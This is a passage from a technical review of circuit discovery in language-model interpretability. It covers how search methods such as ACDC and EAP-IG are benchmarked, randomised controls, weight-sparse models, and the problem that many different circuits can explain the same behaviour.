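A search can miss true edges or include false ones, and both error rates depend on the cut-off. Benchmarks often summarize both rates across all cut-offs with the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that the search ranks a random true edge above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A search can have a high area under the ROC curve and still return a mostly wrong circuit, because true edges are rare. Suppose 10 of a network's 1,000 edges are true, and a search misses 10% of the true edges and includes 5% of the others. The circuit it returns has nine true edges and about 50 false ones.

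On 16 InterpBench networks, ACDC and EAP-IG had the highest areas, followed closely by a learned mask over edges. Plain EAP and a learned mask over whole components did worse. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen score for the component mask about 74% of the time (p ≈ 0.0004). The difference between ACDC and EAP-IG was not significant. Gupta and colleagues conclude from this that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, but 16 networks are too few to establish that.

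The choice of reference circuits affects how the methods rank. Atkinson and Prakash (2024) report in *Automatic Circuit Discovery* that in the original ACDC tests, which relied mostly on circuits found by hand, the overall area under the curve was 0.596 for ACDC and 0.692 for mask learning.

Even when a circuit is built into a network, which edges count as correct can depend on the criterion. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* reports that the listed circuit in one InterpBench network has 30 edges, but that 587 are needed to preserve all of its components' outputs. If a search keeps one of the other 557 edges, that edge is a false positive only when judged against the 30-edge circuit.

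Methods based on learned features can miss steps in a circuit. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small network that computes Boolean logic by a known circuit. Cross-layer transcoders, the basis of Anthropic's attribution graphs, could replace the network's multi-step circuits with sums of single steps and still match its behaviour. In the Dallas example, the equivalent would be a graph that goes from Dallas to Austin and leaves out Texas. Suppressing the Texas features in the original model, as Anthropic did, helps guard against this error.

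### Networks that cannot do the task

A search method can also be tested on a network that has no circuit for the task, where anything it finds is a false positive. Conmy and colleagues scrambled a network so that it could no longer continue repeated sequences. Mask learning and head importance scoring (the older gradient-based ranking) still seemed to find circuits in it, but ACDC did not.

Mask learning may be more vulnerable because it adjusts all its choices together to improve the score, so it can assemble a useful output from unrelated parts. This control doesn't detect missed components, and ACDC does miss some, such as the Negative Name Movers at ordinary thresholds.

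*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such controls should be routine. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis without a correction for multiple comparisons found brain regions that seemed to respond. According to the paper, many methods, including circuit discovery, have produced plausible explanations of random neural networks.

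The proposed test repeats the whole analysis on B randomised versions of the network:

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

The score for a circuit could be faithfulness. If the real network scores better than all 20 randomised networks, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper's own experiments concern probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, predicted whether a film review was positive far better than chance. But none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 randomly initialised copies. The words in a review carry much of the information needed to classify it, and some of that information remains after random processing. A circuit search could have the same problem, so beating chance is a weaker result than beating a randomised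 network.

### Circuits small enough to check by hand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small OpenAI models on Python code in a way meant to produce circuits that a person could check. They did not choose the circuits in advance. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream.

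They tested 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask that removed as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The mask froze each removed node at its average value over the training text. A node was a single neuron or coordinate that a layer reads or writes, and an edge was one nonzero weight. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same general performance.

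The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The first signal determines where a later attention head attends, and the head copies the second signal to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues tested whether a circuit was sufficient for its task by freezing every node outside it, which preserved performance. To test whether the circuit was necessary, they froze only its nodes, and performance fell severely.

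They also used a circuit to predict a mistake. To decide whether a list is nested, one model averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. A long list should dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model made this error on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than the ablations because it comes from the intact model on prompts that the search had not used.

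In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then used the pruning method to search for a circuit that no model should have, one that predicts "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The method found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. The circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 nodes.

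Another test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun 81% of the time, so it was not relying on the second strategy. But many of the 77 circuits that passed the accuracy threshold assigned almost no probability to the right pronoun on these prompts.

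Some nodes also changed roles, including one that responded to men's names in the full model and to women's names in the pruned one. Drori mostly used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, and suspects that replacing nodes with their average values would have been more faithful but would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The results therefore don't refute the circuits that Gao and colleagues checked by hand, but they show that a circuit can be small, have readable nodes and perform well without being faithful to the full model. Drori blames the pruning method for this rather than sparse training.

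### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Even a perfect search can't recover the mechanism if its score prefers the wrong circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* measures how often this happens by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size on two measures:

- **Faithfulness** is how close the circuit's output distribution is to the full model's, measured by KL divergence on 100 prompts.
- **Held-out agreement** is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts. (For the greater-than task, it is how often the answer is valid.)

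A pair counts as misranked if the circuit with higher faithfulness has lower agreement. The agreement test always replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, while the faithfulness test also used averages and zeros.

The researchers ran each search method 30 times per task and compared the circuits it returned. The table shows the share of misranked pairs for four tasks in ordinary language models and, in the last column, for ten InterpBench networks.

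| Search method | Other prompts | Averages | Zeros | InterpBench, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 7.2% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 2.5% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 8.4% |
| Learned edge mask | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 16.2% |

If faithfulness were unrelated to agreement, it would misrank about half of the untied pairs. In the ordinary models, logit difference and probability difference did about as badly as KL divergence, at 16.4% and 17.6% with activations from other prompts.

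Many of these errors were small. When the replacement activations came from other prompts, choosing the wrong circuit in an ordinary model lowered agreement by an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the search method. The researchers tested each prompt with three sets of replacement activations, so in a task with one answer per prompt, a percentage point is three answers out of 300. A different sample of prompts could reverse many of these rankings. Replacing activations with zeros led to larger losses, averaging 11.75 points for misranked pairs from the learned edge mask.

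The researchers also compared the built-in circuits of the InterpBench networks with rival circuits. They made each rival by swapping some of the built-in circuit's edges for the same number of edges from outside, so that it had equal numbers of misses and false positives. When the replacement values were activations from other prompts, choosing by faithfulness gave the wrong circuit in at most 9.3% of cases in any network, with an average error of less than half a point. When the replacement values were zeros, the choice was wrong in up to 77.2% of cases. In another network, it was wrong in 71.7% of cases, with an average error of 61 points. This may be partly because InterpBench training lets components outside the circuit supply constants, which are removed when activations are replaced with zeros.

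High agreement doesn't guarantee the right mechanism either, as the paper acknowledges. In nine of the ten InterpBench networks, EAP-IG's circuits had higher average agreement than the built-in circuit (for example, 100% compared with 97.8%), so at least some of them must differ from it. Because the circuits are the same size, any that differ must miss at least one true edge and include at least one false one. Some of those edges may be harmless, but a search can evidently match a model's behaviour better than the true circuit does without finding that circuit.

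The researchers attribute the misrankings to context distortion, meaning that replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs its components receive. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs whose agreement differed by at least half a point. For each pair, they restored the original activations on some of the excluded connections, trying up to 50 choices of connections. In 96 cases, at least one choice corrected the ranking both on the prompts used to find it and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

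This is good evidence that the altered inputs can cause a misranking. However, a search through 50 options might also overturn many correct rankings, so the 96% doesn't measure the share of misrankings with this cause. Restored activations can also supply information that the circuit wouldn't compute, so the researchers don't propose restoration as a new score.

### From built networks to ordinary ones

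Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their small networks can't be trusted on large ones. They also offer some evidence that the networks are realistic. The weights they examined were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network. When they ablated the components that ACDC rejected, accuracy changed more like it did in ordinary networks than in compiled ones.

EAP is a possible counterexample to their argument. It did poorly on InterpBench but did almost as well as real patching on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because the networks had been trained until every patch gave the intended result. EAP relies on a single gradient, so its failure may be a side effect of that training.

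A success on InterpBench may not carry over to ordinary models either. Each InterpBench network performs only one algorithm, and the training penalises any component that takes over when another changes, so a method can score well without being able to find backup heads like those in GPT-2 small. With all four search methods pooled, faithfulness also misranked 18.0% of pairs in ordinary models, compared with 8.7% in InterpBench networks, though the tasks and circuit sizes differed too.

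The bracket error is the best evidence that ordinary models use mechanisms similar to those in sparse models. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps called bridges that translate activations between them. They changed the coordinate for the type of quotation mark in a sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

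*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models.

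Randomised controls avoid much of this problem because researchers can apply them to the model they are studying. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that these controls require no retraining and that some need only one forward pass, so they are practical even for large models.

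## Whether there is one circuit to find

Whether a head belongs to the circuit has a definite answer only if there is one circuit. If two sets of components pass the same tests but only one includes the head, the tests don't determine whether it belongs. In networks small enough to check exhaustively, many sets do pass the same tests.

### Counting every circuit in a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible subnetwork on its own, deleting all other neurons and connections, and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

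The neurons in each of the 85 circuits can be read as logic gates in many ways. A reading is consistent if each gate's output, computed from its inputs, always matches the value read off the neuron. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, which gives about 45,500 explanations of a function with only four possible inputs.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, though the decline levelled off after four gates. Language models use the same components for many tasks, so they may have fewer explanations too. But a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

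The explanations probably differ less than one would expect from the counts. A subnetwork passes if it gives the right answers, even if it is just a smaller working circuit with idle neurons added, so many of the 85 may be near-copies. Preferring the smallest circuit would remove these copies, but Méloux and colleagues report that selecting by size did not narrow the explanations to one either.

### Causal abstraction and why several algorithms can pass

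A researcher can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Under causal abstraction, a framework developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, the two match when changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons.

An interchange intervention tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm by applying activation patching to both in parallel. In the algorithm, we take a variable's value from a run on one input and insert it into a run on another. In the network, we do the same with the activations of the neurons matched to that variable. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

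Suppose a network adds three numbers. Its hidden neurons h₁, h₂ and h₃ copy the inputs a, b and c, and the output is h₁ + h₂ + h₃. We run it on (1, 2, 3), where the answer is 6, and insert hidden-neuron values from a run on (10, 20, 30).

| Proposed first step | Proposed location | Algorithm after the swap | Network after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a and b | h₁ and h₂ | 30 + 3 = 33 | 10 + 20 + 3 = 33 |
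| Add b and c | h₂ and h₃ | 1 + 50 = 51 | 1 + 20 + 30 = 51 |
| Add a and b | h₁ alone | 30 + 3 = 33 | 10 + 2 + 3 = 15 |

The test correctly rejects the third proposal. The first two pass for any inputs, even though each has the network adding a different pair of numbers first, when it actually adds all three at once. Both are correct if taken to mean only that the two numbers in the pair affect the answer through their sum. Interchange interventions on these neurons can't show that both are wrong about the order of the steps.

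Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms on their XOR network. Both matched it with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the neurons.

Kadu and colleagues state the general rule that an experiment can't distinguish between two explanations that make the same predictions for every internal state it reaches. This rule covers the interactions that single patches miss. Adding results from further experiments can only reduce the number of explanations left.

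### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can repeat a search and compare the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did this with a task that requires only copying. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model should output the target word next.

The researchers divided words into four bands according to how often they occur in the models' training data, and matched the bands for word length. For a fifth condition, the control, they sampled words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. For each condition, they drew three separate sets of prompts and ran ACDC, the edge-deleting search, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This produced 75 circuits.

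At first sight, the models seemed to handle rare and common words differently. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. Circuits for words in the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits for words in different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032, and this difference was statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also bigger.

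But each circuit worked almost as well on the words used to find the others. The researchers started from the edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. In the largest model, adding these edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band they came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97% of the gain on the original band. If the extra edges were specialised for certain words, they should have helped much less on the other bands.

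The edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The edges found in all five recovered only 14% of full accuracy in the largest model and 71% in the smallest. A likely reason is that the model has several routes for some steps and each search keeps only some of them. Even within one band of the largest model, only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches, yet each circuit did about as well on the other searches' prompts as on its own.

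The researchers also swapped activations between prompts from different bands. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time, whether or not the bands matched. This is only limited evidence that the bands share a circuit, because the swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in the largest model, where the activation may already contain the finished answer. Two bands could compute that answer in different ways and still produce the same result when swapped.

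A common scoring method can make a very incomplete circuit look nearly faithful, because it keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if the search selected even one of them. For the edges found in all five conditions, this inflated accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, compared with keeping only the selected edges.

### A control with two real mechanisms

To check that the tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. Under one rule, the model had to copy a word from the prompt. Under the other, it had to use only the query word to look up the answer in a table it had memorised.

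Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads damaged the copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating MLP layers did the reverse. This confirmed, before any circuit search began, that the rules relied on different components.

The same search and tests then gave a very different result. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms when one relies on attention and the other on MLP layers, but they might miss a subtler difference. They also treat an edge as the same wherever in the prompt it operates, so they could fail to distinguish two mechanisms that use the same edges at different words.

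A second set of 75 circuits, for subject-verb agreement, mostly showed the same pattern. Extra edges from one band helped on the other bands 94 to 99% as much as they did on their own, but circuits for rarer words were no longer consistently larger. In one of the five models, circuits did reliably better on their own band, by 1.9 points.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* considers three reasons circuits might differ. The search may be unstable, several small circuits may be equally good, or the model may contain several independent routes. The results directly support the first two. Confirming the third would require ablating several circuits together, to see whether each takes over when the others are missing.

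### How much a circuit depends on the sample and settings

One source of instability is that an edge's effect varies between prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured edge effects in GPT-2 small by patching, and the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. When they used EAP, which estimates the effect of patching from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

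One study repeated EAP-IG searches in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on the names task, subject-verb agreement and the greater-than task. One experiment resampled the original prompts 100 times, so each new dataset repeated some prompts and left out others. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.561, compared with 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. There is no obvious reason for resampling the same prompts to change a circuit more than replacing them, so the lowest figure may partly reflect how this experiment was set up.

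Changing the settings also had a large effect, but some examples are less informative than others. For the names task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of the method found circuits of six and nine edges that shared only one edge (an overlap of 0.071). Both circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, so neither search succeeded, and the difference between their results doesn't show that there are two good circuits.

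On the greater-than task, one combination of settings found a circuit of 28 edges that disagreed with the model on 19% of prompts. Another found a circuit of 10 edges that disagreed on 20%. Their overlap of 0.086 implies that they shared only three edges, so two mostly different circuits matched the model about equally well.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from true non-uniqueness, which would remain even with unlimited data. Some of the variation may come from small samples or poor estimates and could disappear with better methods. The overlap also weights all edges equally, so it could be low even if a few important edges are stable and many minor ones vary.

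### Different prompts, different circuits

Sometimes circuits differ because the model itself treats prompts differently. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the names task, without using patching or corrupted prompts. Its method, ACC++, looks for the earlier outputs that make a head attend to a particular word, and removes them one direction at a time until the head's attention to that word falls below a threshold. It then repeats this for the heads that produced those outputs.

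In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, depending on whether the answer was the first or second opening name. The wording of the sentence made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed smaller clusters that depended on the wording instead.

The two GPT-2 clusters share many components, including L9H9, the Name Mover with the largest effect, but L9H9 receives very different input in each. When the answer is the second name, four earlier heads mark it with a signal, automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair", and L9H9 responds to that signal. When the answer is the first name, L9H9 relies on more general cues about repetition and sentence structure. L9H9 can therefore belong to both circuits without having quite the same role in each, a difference that a list of components would not show.

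Franco and colleagues caution that the descriptions are suggestive rather than conclusive because a language model judged them. They also did not test whether a circuit from one cluster works on prompts from the other, so the clusters alone could be another case of circuits that look different but do the same thing. The different signals reaching L9H9 are stronger evidence of a real difference.

The number of circuits can also depend on how similar two circuits must be to count as one. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. It ranked the edges of Gemma-2-2B by importance for each type, then grouped types with similar rankings. Requiring a rank correlation of 0.4 gave a single group, 0.6 gave about five, and a value close to 1 put every type in its own group.

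Problems with the longer number first and problems with the longer number second fell into different groups at a threshold of 0.6. Swapping the two lengths sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. This doesn't prove that the different circuits cause the errors, but it is a reason to think the groups aren't just a product of the threshold.

### Stating what the evidence can identify

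Two position papers from 2026 argue that researchers should say which alternative explanations their experiments rule out. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the exact quantity they estimate, the kinds of intervention they use, and the set of explanations that those interventions can't tell apart. For a Name Mover head, the quantity might be the average change in logit difference after replacing the head's output with its output on a three-name sentence. The set would then include every circuit that predicts the same change.

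They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. You can tell them apart with a magnet, but not by looking at them or weighing them. Similarly, what counts as one explanation depends on the experiments available, and a new kind of intervention may split it into several.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow a norm from economics, where researchers who claim a causal effect normally state the assumptions it rests on. They list three for activation patching:

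- The chosen components account for all the causal pathways.
- The patch does not activate a dormant pathway.
- The metric captures the behaviour in question.

They ask authors to test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumption failed. They do not accept a high faithfulness score as a substitute.

To show that the problem is common, Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found none with a section on such assumptions. Eight of the ten at least partly treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions behind it. Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers, but the two people who classified these saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so the larger audit can't show what the papers disclose in their main text.

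The audit's standard is also narrow. It records no test that could have refuted the claims of Wang and colleagues about the names task. Yet their greedy search for missing components tested the first assumption, and the circuit did badly. Wang and colleagues had done much of what Lin and Liu ask for without using the same terms. Still, a list of assumptions would help readers notice which ones nobody has tested.

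### Stable cores and what a guarantee covers

A unique circuit may be unnecessary. Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations can be acceptable if the aim is to predict or control a model, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions. Any of these explanations will do for predictions they share, but that doesn't help someone who wants to disable a behaviour and has found only one of the routes that produce it.

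Even if several circuits are valid, they may agree on the important parts. In the copying task, the edges found in all five conditions included most of the known copying mechanism, in which previous-token heads pass information to induction heads. The edges that varied came disproportionately from heads that attend mainly to the start of the text or spread their attention widely. It is therefore much safer to claim that the induction heads belong to the circuit than to claim that a particular edge from one search does.

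*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running at least three searches and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. This removes many edges that a search kept by chance, but it can also remove something the model needs. Suppose any one of three edges is enough for a certain step, and each of three searches keeps a different one. None of these edges appears in most searches, so the combined circuit can't perform the step. Combined circuits worked well in the Pythia models, but researchers have to check each new one by measuring the model's accuracy with only the selected edges intact.

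The paper also recommends testing each circuit on the other conditions before concluding that the mechanisms differ. Overlap alone doesn't reliably show whether two circuits use the same mechanism. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets exceeds 0.8. In the copying task, where the repeated searches used new prompts instead of resampled ones, none of the five models reached that level, even though the circuits were nearly interchangeable.

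Formal guarantees address narrower questions than whether there is only one circuit. Asiaee's certified intervals cover only the sampling error in one circuit's score, so two circuits that share few edges could both have high certified scores.

Even if a search always returns the same circuit, that circuit may not be the only one. If ACDC always tests the two inputs of an OR unit in the same order, it always keeps the same one, although the other could produce the behaviour just as well.
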